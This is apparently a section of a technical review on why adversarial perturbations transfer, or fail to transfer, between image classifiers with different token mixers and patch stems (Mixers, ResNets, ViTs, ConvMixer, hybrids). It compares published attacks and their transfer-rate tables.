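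Two results count against this explanation. The Mixers behaved normally in the group's other tests, so the fault would have to be confined to the universal one. The pattern made on Mixer-B also raised ResNet-50's error to 30.6%, about as much as the pattern from ViT-L/16 did, which suggests that the Mixer was working properly when the group computed its gradients. If there was a mistake, it more likely came later, when the group measured the error rates.

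Nobody appears to have published a replication. Later work on universal perturbations has not provided one; *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025), for instance, evaluates its patterns on CNNs. An evaluation fault seems the more likely explanation for the 95% figure, which should not count as evidence about token mixing until someone repeats the test. A simple first check would be to run the Mixers through the same code with the perturbation set to zero and see whether the error rates return to 13.8% and 20.0%.

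## Changing how a source model mixes spatial information

Released models differ in many ways besides token mixing, so a more direct test is to change how information moves through one trained network, but only while the attack computes its gradients. The weights, stem, training recipe and target stay the same. If transfer depends on how similarly the source and target mix tokens, making the source mix more like one kind of target should help mainly against that kind. If the change helps against every kind of target, it probably just keeps the perturbation from overfitting to the source.

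### Masking the layers of a Mixer

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer* introduced an attack of this type in 2022, called Maxwell's demon Attack. At every step of the attack, it multiplies the token table X that enters each Mixer layer, entry by entry, by a mask M:

X′ = M ⊙ X.

With probability P, the mask is random, and each entry is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With probability 1 − P, the mask is all ones and changes nothing. The paper uses P = 0.7 and p = 0.8, so a layer loses 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of its input values on average.

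With the mask in place, the token-mixing half of the layer becomes

U = X′ + W₂ σ( W₁ LN(X′) ).

The masked table appears in both the skip connection and the token-mixing MLP. The channel-mixing MLP then works on U, so the deletions reach it as well. The paper describes this as breaking the Mixer's token-mixing and channel-mixing mechanisms, and also compares it to dropout, a training method that randomly sets features to zero. The dropout comparison is closer, because the attack doesn't change W₁ or W₂ or add a new route between positions.

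The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images that every model classified correctly, so the transfer rates do not include errors on clean images. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ran for 50 steps. The table gives the transfer rate of a momentum attack without and with the mask, using the base Mixer, the large Mixer and a variant with gated MLPs as sources.

| Source | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B | ResMLP-36 |
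|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | 21.3 → 41.6 | 9.6 → 22.6 | 8.7 → 22.0 | 12.3 → 38.7 | 21.5 → 52.2 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 16.9 → 26.5 | 7.0 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 6.2 | 2.8 → 5.9 | 8.5 → 13.6 |
| Gated Mixer | 32.6 → 33.1 | 15.3 → 19.3 | 15.5 → 22.9 | 23.8 → 39.0 | 46.9 → 71.6 |

With Mixer-B as the source, the mask roughly doubled or tripled the rate on all five targets. The relative gain was largest on DeiT-B, a transformer, and smaller on ResMLP-36, which mixes tokens much as the source does. Under plain PGD, the gain was largest on the convolutional networks. The rate rose from 5.4% to 27.7% on VGG-16, but only from 18.5% to 33.7% on ResMLP-36. The gain doesn't vary consistently with the target's token mixer, as we would expect if the mask mainly reduces overfitting to the source.

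The mask also has a stronger effect on deeper networks. If the layers draw their masks independently, a value that the patch embedding writes into the table has an 86% chance of surviving each mask along the skip connections. About 16% of such values survive all 12 layers of Mixer-B, but fewer than 3% survive the 24 layers of Mixer-L or the gated Mixer. Both probabilities were tuned on Mixer-B alone, using fooling rates on target models, so weaker masking might have worked better on the other two sources.

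Testing whether token mixing matters here would require masking the inputs to the token-mixing and channel-mixing MLPs separately and comparing the results. The paper's ablation instead varies P, the probability that masking is applied. Masking every time, rather than 70% of the time, lowered transfer from Mixer-B to DenseNet-201, a CNN.

When the paper combined the mask with methods that use predictions from every layer, perturbations from Mixer-B fooled VGG-16, MobileNet-V2 and an adversarially trained EfficientNet more often than perturbations from DenseNet-201 did. All three targets are convolutional, like DenseNet-201, so sharing an operator with the target did not guarantee a better source. The comparison somewhat favors Mixer-B, because the mask is designed for Mixer layers and DenseNet-201 had no equivalent.

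*Maxwell's Demon in MLP-Mixer* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of this work, reports improvements of up to 55.9%, compared with 38.0 points in the preprint. It also reports tests of the attack on defended networks, including two adversarially trained ResNet-50s and a ResNet-152 that denoises its features.

### Three Mixers, three very different sources

In the unmasked PGD attacks, perturbations from Mixer-L fooled ResMLP-36 on 2.5% of images, those from Mixer-B on 18.5%, and those from the gated Mixer on 30.9%. The best source was about twelve times as effective as the worst, although all three cut the image into 16-pixel patches, keep a constant grid and mix tokens with an MLP across all positions.

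The gated Mixer has a somewhat different operator. Wightman (2021), in *timm/models/mlp_mixer.py*, provides the code for these networks in timm, the model library that Lyu's group used. The file includes only one gated Mixer with trained weights, so this is presumably the one they attacked. In both MLPs of each layer, one half of the hidden features multiplies the other half. This gate depends on the image, so the effective mixing weights change with the input, as they do in attention. Input-dependent mixing evidently does not hinder transfer much. The gated Mixer fooled ResMLP-36 most often, even though ResMLP-36 has fixed mixing weights and a perturbation that exploits input-dependent mixing might fail on such a network.

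The three networks also differ in size and training, so we can't credit the gate with the improvement. Mixer-B has 12 layers and 768 channels, Mixer-L has 24 layers and 1,024 channels, and the gated Mixer has 24 layers and 384 channels. Depth alone can't explain why Mixer-L is such a poor source, since the gated Mixer is just as deep.

Their training histories are harder to establish. Hugging Face's *Model card for gmixer_24_224.ra3_in1k* states that Ross Wightman trained the gated Mixer on ImageNet-1K, with a recipe identified only as "ra3" in the model's name. Hugging Face's *Model card for mixer_l16_224.goog_in21k_ft_in1k* describes Mixer-L as pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, but the model's accuracy makes that doubtful. The MMClassification library, which converted its Mixer weights from timm, lists the base and large models of Tolstikhin and colleagues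 at 76.68% and 72.34% and labels both "From scratch". Tolstikhin and colleagues themselves reported 76.44% for a Mixer-B trained from scratch, but 82.84% for a Mixer-L pretrained on ImageNet-21K at the same resolution. The public Mixer-L scores about ten points below that pretrained model, so most likely the card is wrong and both public Mixers were trained from scratch.

Tolstikhin's group found that Mixer-B trained from scratch reached about the same training loss as ViT-B but was 3% less accurate on new images, and that the gap was larger for the large models. According to Demontis's group, a network that overfits its training set should be a poor source. If so, overfitting would explain much of the difference between Mixers and ViTs as sources.

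The mask results support this explanation. Before masking, the gated Mixer fooled DeiT-B about twice as often as Mixer-B did (23.8% against 12.3%). After masking, the rates were 39.0% and 38.7%. On ViT-B/16, the gap shrank from 6.8 points to 0.9. A dropout-like mask should remove a gap caused by overfitting, while a gap caused by a real difference between the operators would be more likely to persist. A large gap remained on ResMLP-36, at 71.6% against 52.2%, so the gated Mixer may still share something specific with that network. The cause could be the gate, the narrower layers or the training recipe.

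Overfitting may also explain some of the disagreement between the two sets of measurements on plain Mixer sources. Benz's group used seven attack steps, while Lyu's group used fifty. Extra steps tend to fit a perturbation more closely to its source, which would hurt transfer most when the source is itself overfitted.

The study includes one more useful target. SwinMLP-B keeps Swin's 4-pixel patches and four stages but replaces attention with an MLP inside small windows. DeiT-B uses attention but has the same patch size and constant grid as the Mixers. If having an MLP as the token mixer mattered more than the surrounding layout, Mixers should fool SwinMLP more often than DeiT. For the gated Mixer, the opposite was true under all four base attacks:

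| Attack on the gated Mixer | SwinMLP-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.4 | 13.2 |
| Momentum | 12.9 | 23.8 |
| Diverse inputs | 23.8 | 40.7 |
| Translation-invariant (blurs the gradient) | 4.9 | 12.9 |

Adversarial examples made on Mixer-B fooled DeiT more often than SwinMLP under two of the attacks and less often under the other two. Those made on Mixer-L fooled SwinMLP slightly more often than DeiT, but all of Mixer-L's rates were below 4%. The comparison has two weaknesses. SwinMLP may be harder to fool in general, and its MLP works within windows, whereas a Mixer's covers the whole image. Still, examples from the best of the three Mixer sources transferred far better to a network with a similar layout and different token mixing than to one with an MLP mixer in a different layout.

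### Moving pixels inside a ResNet

The Feature Permutation Attack goes in the other direction and tries to make a convolutional source behave like a transformer or a Mixer. Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, suggest that perturbations from CNNs transfer poorly to ViTs and MLP models because CNNs don't capture long-range relations. Their remedy is to rearrange the values inside some of a ResNet-50's feature maps during the attack. (A feature map is the grid of values for one channel.)

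In the notation used earlier, this replaces X with ΠX for the chosen channels, where Π is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column. This is a form of token mixing, but a random one that the network never learned to use. The attack draws new permutations at every step. It needs no extra parameters and almost no extra time. On 5,000 images, plain I-FGSM took 4.2 minutes and the slower variant of the new attack took 4.3, so more gradient computation can't explain any improvement.

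One variant, the random shuffle, can move a value anywhere in its feature map. The other, the neighbour swap, exchanges each value with one of the four next to it. Wu and Luo tested both with I-FGSM for 50 steps at 8/255, on 5,000 correctly classified images. The table shows the average transfer rate within each family of targets for both variants and for three older attacks from the same study. These averages come from the rates for individual targets, because the overall averages printed in the paper don't match its own figures.

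| Attack on ResNet-50 | 7 CNNs | 4 transformers | 3 MLP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 34.3 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Translation-invariant | 39.8 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| Diverse inputs | 55.4 | 11.0 | 15.3 |
| Random shuffle | 50.1 | 16.1 | 19.0 |
| Neighbour swap | 60.4 | 25.5 | 30.8 |

The neighbour swap raised the rate from 8.76% to 30.16% on Mixer-B and from 4.38% to 25.38% on ViT-B, while the random shuffle raised it to only 18.46% and 16.39%. Wu and Luo hold that both variants establish long-range connections, but the neighbour swap hardly does. After a swap, a 3 × 3 convolution can draw on values two positions away instead of one, which is still less than the reach of a ConvNeXt's 7 × 7 kernel. If long-range connections explained the gains, the shuffle, which does create them, should have raised the rate more than the swap.

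However, the shuffle might have done worse because it moved fewer values or because it acted at a later layer. Wu and Luo shuffled values within about 6% of the channels on average, after the "fifth convolutional block", and swapped neighbours in about 30%, after the second. They probably mean the fifth of ResNet-50's 16 residual blocks. Shuffling after the last of its five stages would have no effect, because the network then averages each feature map over all positions.

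Their ablations make the first possibility unlikely. The shuffle worked well only when it affected a small share of the channels, and moving more values made it worse. It also worked better in later layers, where the feature maps are smaller. The neighbour swap worked well at every share and layer they tried. The shuffle therefore did worse than the neighbour swap in the main comparison even though the settings favoured it.

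The strongest evidence for Wu and Luo's explanation is the comparison between the shuffle and the diverse-inputs attack. The shuffle did worse than diverse inputs on six of the seven CNNs (all except ResNet-152) and better on all seven transformers and MLP models. A general reduction in overfitting should help against both groups, so this trade-off suggests that long-range shuffling makes the perturbation somewhat better suited to networks with wider mixing. Shuffling also scrambles the image's content, which could hide part of the benefit.

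Swin-B uses windowed attention, so long-range connections in the source model should help less against it than against ViT-B. The neighbour swap added 20.8 points on Swin-B and 21.0 on ViT-B, and the shuffle added 10.7 on Swin-B and 12.0 on ViT-B. Both differences are in the predicted direction but very small.

The results on CNN targets are also evidence against the explanation. The neighbour swap added an average of 26 points on CNNs, 21 on transformers and 23 on MLP models. The relative gains on transformers were much larger, but a rate that starts at 4% can grow by a much larger factor than one that starts higher. Wu and Luo attribute the improvement on CNNs to wider receptive fields, more varied features and an effect like attacking many models at once. The last two would help against any target, so they could explain the gains on transformers without long-range mixing.

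Alternatively, the swap may work as a blur. Averaged over many steps, replacing each value with a randomly chosen neighbour smooths the feature map, which could reduce a ResNet's reliance on fine texture. But the translation-invariant attack, which blurs the gradient at the input, raised the average rate on transformers only from 4.3% to 5.5%, so if smoothing explains the swap's effect, it has to happen inside the network. The attack needs a control that adds noise to the same channels, or deletes values from them, without moving anything. The Mixer mask, which deletes values without moving them, is a rough version of that control on a different source, and it also improved transfer to every family.

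An attacker can also get much better transfer from a ResNet without changing its token mixing. Li and colleagues combined a momentum attack with random noise, resizing, shifts and dropped patches of the perturbation. With an ordinary ResNet-152 as the source and the same budget of 8/255, ViT-B misclassified 50.5% of the images and Mixer-B 53.9%. Wu and Luo's best results on those targets, from combining neighbour swaps with diverse inputs, were 29.65% and 36.16%. The two studies used different sources, images and numbers of steps, so the comparison is only approximate, but local convolution in the source clearly doesn't prevent substantial transfer to networks that mix globally.

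### Reading a prediction from every layer

Self-ensemble, an attack from 2021 designed for ViTs, changes how much token mixing the gradient passes through. Normally the classifier reads only the output of the last block. Self-ensemble applies the same classifier to the output of every block and averages the results:

F(x) = (1/n) Σₖ c(hₖ(x)),

where hₖ(x) is the output of block k, c is the final classifier and n is the number of blocks. The perturbation now has to fool shallow versions of the network, in which tokens have exchanged little information, as well as the full one. The method works only if the blocks have outputs of the same size, which a Mixer's constant grid guarantees.

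Published results on Mixers seem to conflict. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer* reported that self-ensemble had no significant effect until the mask was added. In the benchmark by Li's group, it lowered the average accuracy of nine targets from 46.60% to 35.58% with Mixer-B as the source, which is a large improvement for the attacker. The difference probably lies in the underlying attack. The Mixer paper used simple ones, while the figure from Li's group comes from their strong combination of augmentations and momentum. With plain I-FGSM, Li's group also found little effect:

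| Source | I-FGSM: normal → self-ensemble | Stronger attack: normal → self-ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B | 94.37 → 92.34 | 46.60 → 35.58 |
| DeiT-B | 90.28 → 89.18 | 36.58 → 18.61 |
| BEiT-B | 89.56 → 89.34 | 33.72 → 24.70 |
| ViT-B | 90.28 → 90.15 | 32.74 → 35.93 |

These figures are the targets' remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer. The pattern on Mixer-B held at a budget of 16/255, where self-ensemble lowered accuracy from 21.99% to 9.24% with the stronger attack. On 15 other targets, mostly large and recent CNNs and transformers, the drop at 8/255 was smaller, from 67.43% to 61.26%.

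The transformer rows are more useful for judging token mixing. Li's group points out that ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture but were trained differently. With the stronger attack, self-ensemble made DeiT-B a much better source and ViT-B a slightly worse one. Mixer-B, which has no attention, responded more like DeiT-B and BEiT-B than ViT-B did. Whether a source benefits from self-ensemble therefore depends on more than its token mixer. Training is the obvious candidate, possibly because it affects how well the final classifier can use features from early blocks.

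### Replacing only the operator

All of these attacks alter a network after training, so its weights no longer suit the modified operation. A permutation in a ResNet imitates attention poorly, and masking a Mixer does not turn it into a different architecture. A better experiment would train several networks with the same stem, stages, channel MLPs and training recipe but different token mixers, then measure transfer between them.

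Yu's group built PoolFormer for a comparison of this kind, but they compared accuracy, not transfer. The group later built ConvFormer, which mixes tokens by convolution throughout, and CAFormer, which uses convolution in the first two stages and attention in the last two. Li and colleagues included a CAFormer among their 15 additional targets but reported only the average over all 15, so the effect of its mixer can't be determined from that result.

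PoolFormer does not appear in that benchmark or among the models that Wu and Luo or the 2022 Mixer study list. Neither do state-space vision models, which process the patches as a sequence and carry a running summary from one patch to the next. These experiments therefore provide no evidence on how perturbations transfer to or from pooling or state-space mixers.

Networks suitable for a first test already exist. Wightman's code builds Mixer, ResMLP and gMLP from a single class that supplies the patch embedding, the constant grid and the classifier, and takes the block type as a setting. Its trained gated Mixer and gMLP are both labeled with the recipe "ra3" and the dataset ImageNet-1K. They are closer in training than the three Mixers that Lyu's group compared, but they are still an imperfect match because they differ in depth and width as well as in token mixing.

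Comparing ConvFormer with CAFormer, which uses a different token mixer in its later stages, would be a sharper test. If the token mixer governs transfer, ConvFormer's perturbations should work relatively better on ConvNeXt, and CAFormer's should work relatively better on ViT. If both sources succeed about equally on both targets, the mixer in the later stages matters little. The comparison would need several training runs of each network, because perturbations from separately trained networks with the same architecture can also transfer differently.

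## Cutting the image into patches

The gated Mixer fooled DeiT-B more often than it fooled SwinMLP-B, and like DeiT-B it cuts images into 16-pixel patches. Patching is the network's step nearest the pixels, and the way gradients pass through it gives reason to expect that it affects transfer.

### How a patch shapes the gradient

Let x_p be the 768 pixel values in one 16 × 16 patch. The stem turns them into a token,

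z_p = E x_p + b,

with the same weights E and b for every patch. By the chain rule, the loss gradient for those pixels is

∇L(x_p) = Eᵀ ∇L(z_p).

Each pixel belongs to one patch, so its gradient comes through one token. Two neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a patch border get their gradients from different tokens, and the stem does nothing to smooth the difference. The same E is applied to every patch, so if its weights are larger in the middle of a patch than at the edge, that unevenness repeats every 16 pixels. A ResNet's stem uses overlapping 7 × 7 windows with a stride of 2, so a pixel in the interior of the image lies in 9, 12 or 16 windows. Its gradient is a sum over these windows, most of which also contain the pixel next to it.

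Benz and colleagues illustrated the difference with a training set of two images, one per class. Each shows a black stripe through the centre of a grey square, vertical in one image and horizontal in the other. They trained a CNN, a fully connected network and a ViT to tell the images apart, then attacked all three. Each network had fewer than five million parameters.

The CNN's perturbation consisted of stripes repeated across the whole image. The perturbation for the fully connected network had mainly one stripe, in the centre, and the ViT's was made of squares. In the first two cases, the perturbation adds the other class's stripe. A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so a stripe affects its output wherever it appears. The fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel and has learned only about the centre. The group thinks the squares probably come from the ViT's division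 of the image into patches.

Two training images are enough to show that a patch-based network may produce a square pattern even when the data contain no squares, but not to measure how strong the pattern is on photographs. The group did not test any of these perturbations on a second network. It concedes that success rates on two samples are not very informative and that the link it draws between shift-invariance and the weakness of CNNs is vague.

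The grid does appear on photographs, though. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) found that PGD perturbations made on ViTs clearly followed the patch borders, while those made on ResNets had no such structure. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so differences in gradient size between pixels cannot alone explain the grid. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) reported a strong grid for DeiT and a milder one for XCiT, a transformer with convolutions inside its blocks. Benz's group also noticed tiles in the universal perturbations made on ViTs and Mixers. All three groups identified these patterns by eye, without measuring their strength.

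### Shifting the grid and changing its spacing

A patch embedding multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so a fine pattern has its intended effect only if it lines up with the weights. For example, a perturbation might consist of one-pixel-wide stripes that alternately lighten and darken the image. Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel reverses the sign of every value, which also reverses the sign of each filter's response to them. A perturbation fitted to one patch grid could therefore fail on a network that divides the image differently.

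Every line of a 16-pixel grid is also a line of the 4-pixel grid in Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, although the filters applied to the patches differ. The 7-pixel grid of ConvMixer-1536/20 lines up with a 16-pixel grid only every 112 pixels, so in a 224-pixel image the two share only one vertical and one horizontal interior line.

Cropping a multiple of 16 pixels from the edge keeps a 16-pixel grid aligned, and any other crop shifts it. Resizing changes the grid's spacing. A common routine enlarges the image from 224 to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, which stretches each 16-pixel cell to about 18.3 pixels, so the offset between the old grid and the new one varies across the image. Li and colleagues measured the loss from preprocessing with a ResNet-50 source, which has no patch grid, so we can't tell from their result whether patch-based sources lose more.

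Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, measured how fast a ViT's gradient changes when the patch grid moves. They took two random crops of the same image and computed the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) between the gradients in the region the crops share. The similarity fell below 0.1 once the shared area was less than 80% of the combined area. ResNet-50's gradient pattern stayed consistent when large regions overlapped, though they support this only with a visual comparison and give no number.

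They blame the fixed grid, because even a tiny shift changes which pixels each token contains and, in turn, the attention weights. They add that a ViT's gradient is concentrated in sharp spikes, so two similar patterns offset by a few pixels barely overlap. The second cause would matter for any network with spiky gradients, whatever its stem.

A perturbation may still work after the gradient changes, so moving the finished noise is a more direct test. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) did this in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* with adversarial patches, where the attacker completely rewrites one small square of the image and changes nothing else. Noise made for one patch of a DeiT still worked when they moved it to another patch on the grid, but much less well when they shifted it by a single pixel. In both cases, it hardly transferred to other models. *Patch-Fool* (2022)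 found that distance matters even on the grid, with noise made for the central patch working fairly well on neighbouring patches and poorly on distant ones.

Off-grid noise can still work if the attacker optimizes it for that position. Croce and Hein optimized 16-pixel adversarial patches placed over the corners where four tokens meet, and DeiT-S misclassified all 1,000 test images, just as it did with aligned patches. The one-pixel shift in the earlier test must therefore have spoiled only that particular noise. These tests used small squares with no limit on how far a pixel could change, and a faint perturbation spread over 196 image patches might tolerate a shift better or worse.

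For whole-image perturbations, Bhojanapalli and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of patch size. They made PGD perturbations on ViTs with 16-pixel and 32-pixel patches and tried them on ResNets. The budget was only 1/255, so all the effects are small. Perturbations from the 16-pixel ViTs lowered ResNet accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points, and those from the 32-pixel ViTs lowered it by 0.6 to 1.7. When model size and training data were matched, the 16-pixel version lowered accuracy more in all six comparisons. However, each ViT was paired with a different ResNet, so patch size was not the only difference between tests. The tests also used 1,000 images, so a one-point difference amounts to ten images.

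The same study shifted clean images by up to 16 pixels and rotated them by up to 30 degrees, looking for any combination that caused an error. ViTs with 16-pixel patches were about as robust as comparable ResNets, but those with 32-pixel patches were much less robust. Large patches evidently make a target model more sensitive to alignment, which is at least consistent with the idea that a misaligned perturbation is less effective.

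### Masking patches and blurring their borders

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, introduced PatchOut, an attack that updates only some of the patches at each step. It picks 130 of the 196 patches at random and computes the gradient of the loss at

x + M ⊙ δ,

where δ is the perturbation and M is 1 inside the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere. The noise in any one patch then has to work alongside a different set of patches each time.

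The test used ViT-B/16 as the source, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. The table gives average transfer rates. The "two other changes" are adding a term that rewards a larger overall perturbation and blocking gradients that pass through the attention weights.

| Attack on ViT-B/16 | Transformers | CNNs | Robustly trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.0 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
| PatchOut | 34.9 | 12.6 | 7.1 |
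| Two other changes | 49.7 | 22.4 | 13.5 |
| Two other changes and PatchOut | 59.2 | 36.2 | 23.9 |

On its own, PatchOut added 8.0 points on transformers and only 1.9 on CNNs. Combined with the attack's other changes, it added 9.5 on transformers and 13.9 on CNNs. If PatchOut worked by making the perturbation less dependent on the source model's patches, it should help most on CNNs, which don't have patches. The results fit that explanation only when PatchOut is combined with the other changes.

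The mask is also poorly suited to removing a grid, because its own edges follow the patch borders. It does disrupt interactions between patches. Wei and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced overfitting, and in their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that methods that manipulate patch interactions make gradients more diverse. A useful control would mask the same area in squares that straddle the patch borders, but Wei and colleagues did not include one.

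Two of their comparison attacks are more informative about the grid. The blur in the translation-invariant attack softens the joins between patches, and the random resizing in the diverse-inputs attack moves the source's grid to a different place on the perturbation from step to step. These averages, calculated from the rates for individual targets, cover four transformer sources:

| Attack | 8 transformers | 4 CNNs | 3 robustly trained CNNs |
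|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 26.2 | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| Translation-invariant | 20.9 | 20.8 | 17.8 |
| Diverse inputs | 45.6 | 29.0 | 14.7 |

Blurring lowered the rate on all eight transformers and raised it on all seven CNNs. This would be expected if sharp patch borders help attacks on targets with patches and hinder attacks on targets with overlapping filters. Frequency alone is a less natural explanation, since ViTs rely more on low frequencies, which a blur preserves.

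But one of the eight transformers, Visformer-S, has a 7 × 7 convolutional stem, and blurring lowered its rate as well, from 22.7% to 19.0%, so the stem can't be the whole reason. The gain from diverse inputs is also weak evidence about the patch grid, because that attack helps a ResNet source too, and a ResNet has no patch grid.

### ConvMixer: patches with convolution

Like a ViT, ConvMixer cuts the image into patches and keeps the grid the same size throughout the network, but it uses depthwise convolution, as ConvNeXt does. *On the Adversarial Transferability of ConvMixer Models* (Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) used it to test whether patch embedding causes the low transfer between CNNs and ViTs.

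They compared ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16, ViT and ConvMixer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which they enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels. They ran each of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test suite, separately with a perturbation budget of 8/255. APGD-ce is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and aims for any wrong class, while APGD-t aims for a chosen one. FAB-t looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. Square changes random squares of the image and uses only the source model's outputs. They counted errors only on images that both the source and target models classify correctly without noise.

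| Source → target | APGD-ce | APGD-t | FAB-t | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-50 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 1.4 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-18 → VGG-16 | 54.4 | 33.1 | 0.7 | 7.7 |
| ResNet-18 → ViT | 32.2 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-18 → ConvMixer | 17.2 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| ConvMixer → ResNet-18 | 48.9 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| ConvMixer → ResNet-50 | 47.6 | 26.3 | 0.5 | 10.4 |
| ConvMixer → VGG-16 | 40.9 | 27.2 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
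| ConvMixer → ViT | 36.5 | 10.6 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

When Iijima and colleagues call ConvMixer "weak to adversarial transferability" in their abstract, they mean that using ConvMixer reduces transfer. Their conclusion makes this clear, though the phrase sounds as if other models' perturbations fool ConvMixer easily.

ConvMixer resists adversarial examples from ResNet-18 well. It had the lowest transfer rate of the four under APGD-ce, though ViT had the lowest under the other three attacks. According to the text, ConvMixer's own adversarial examples could not mislead the other models, but under APGD-ce they fooled both ResNets nearly half the time and fooled ViT more often than ResNet-18's did. ResNet-18 and ConvMixer are the only pair tested in both directions, and transfer from ConvMixer to ResNet-18 was almost three times as common as transfer from ResNet-18 to ConvMixer.

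The results with ConvMixer as the target fit the patch hypothesis. ConvMixer mixes tokens by convolution, but adversarial examples made on ResNet-18 fooled it far less often than they fooled VGG-16, so sharing convolution was not enough for easy transfer. The results with ConvMixer as the source fit the hypothesis less well. If patches mattered most, examples made on ConvMixer should fool ViT more often than they fool the CNNs, but they fooled ViT least often under every attack.

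ViT may simply be harder to fool, so a fairer test is how transfer to each target changes when the attacker replaces ResNet-18 with ConvMixer. Under APGD-ce, the transfer rate rises by 4.3 points on ViT and falls by 13.5 points on VGG-16. Under APGD-t, it rises by 5.1 points on ViT and falls by 5.9 points on VGG-16. The hypothesis predicts this shift towards the target with patches, since ConvMixer also uses patches, but the two models also share a constant grid, which could contribute to the shift. The most useful missing measurement is transfer from ViT to ConvMixer, which is unavailable because the study never used ViT as a source.

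Enlarging the data set's images from 32 pixels to 224 multiplies their width by seven, so if this ConvMixer had 7-pixel patches, each patch covered about one original pixel. Its training images would then have had almost no detail inside a patch, unlike ordinary photographs.

Iijima and colleagues also trained ConvMixers on encrypted images, as a possible defence. One encryption method shuffles the pixels inside each block with a secret key. APGD-ce perturbations from the plain ConvMixer still fooled these models on 71% to 75% of images, well above their rate on any other architecture. If every block has the same shuffle and the blocks coincide with the patches, a patch embedding can undo the encryption by reordering its weights, which would help explain the high rate. A stronger cipher, which changes the pixel values themselves, cut the rate to about 31%.

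### Replacing the patches with a small convolutional stem

A cleaner test would change only a network's stem and measure transfer before and after. Nobody appears to have published one, including in 2025 and 2026. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) changed the stem but measured how well adversarially trained networks withstand an attacker who has their weights. A new stem could make a network harder to fool directly without affecting which other networks share its mistakes.

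In ViT-S and in a ConvNeXt with a constant grid, they replaced the 16-pixel patches with four convolutions of stride 2, each followed by normalization and GELU. In the standard ConvNeXt-T, they replaced the 4-pixel patches with two 3 × 3 convolutions. They trained every network against perturbations that change each pixel by at most 4/255. They then tested the networks against these perturbations and two kinds absent from training, one limited in overall length (ℓ2) and the other in the sum of its absolute changes (ℓ1). The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly after the longest training.

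| Network and stem | Per-pixel limit | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, patches | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutions | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| Constant-grid ConvNeXt-S, patches | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| Constant-grid ConvNeXt-S, convolutions | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.9 |
| ViT-S, patches | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S, convolutions | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

The convolutional stem added between 0.9 and 4.1 points against the attack used in training. It added about ten points or more against the two attacks not used in training, on all three networks, including the one whose patches were only four pixels wide.

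The size of the effect depends on training. When Singh and colleagues started adversarial training from a well-trained ordinary ConvNeXt-T with only light augmentation, both stems gave 42.4% under the ℓ2 attack. The ten-point gap appeared after they added heavy augmentation, and it was smaller in larger networks. With 50 epochs of training, the convolutional stem raised ViT-B's ℓ2 result from 52.1% to 54.4% and lowered its ℓ1 result from 33.1% to 31.2%.

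Croce and Hein, two of the same researchers, had earlier found what looks like the opposite. They gave ResNet-50 a patchifying stem, and after brief adversarial training its accuracy under the ℓ2 attack rose from 16.7% to 35.4%, while its accuracy under the per-pixel attack barely changed. They suggested that patches help because the stem reduces the input separately within disjoint groups of pixels. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the later results, where removing the patches helped.

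The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on the particular convolutional stem. ResNet-50's original stem has a single convolution, while the later stems stack small convolutions with a nonlinearity after each. Both have overlapping windows, so overlap alone can't explain the gains.

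## Networks that combine convolution and attention

A convolutional stem is one of the smaller ways to bring convolution into a transformer. Hybrids differ in how much convolution they use and where they put it, so there is no obvious reason for them all to transfer alike.

### Where the convolution sits

The table sorts the main hybrids by the position of their convolutions. The last column gives the behaviour to expect if the layers nearest the pixels matter most for transfer.

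| Position of the convolution | Network | Design | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole CNN in front | ViT-B/16-Res | ResNet-50 processes the image, and each position of its feature map becomes a token | Close to a ResNet |
| Stem | LeViT | Four 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 2, then attention on a shrinking grid | Between a CNN and a ViT |
| Early stages | Visformer | Convolutional stem and first stage, then attention | Closer to a CNN than LeViT is |
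| Inside attention | CoaT | Depthwise convolutions supply position information to the attention layers | Close to a transformer |
| Beside attention | MaxViT | Each block has a convolution, then attention within windows, then attention across the image | Between the two |
| All but some layers | BoTNet, hybrid HaloNet | A ResNet with attention in place of some 3 × 3 convolutions | Close to a ResNet |
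| Initial weights only | ConViT | A ViT whose attention starts out imitating convolution | Close to a ViT |

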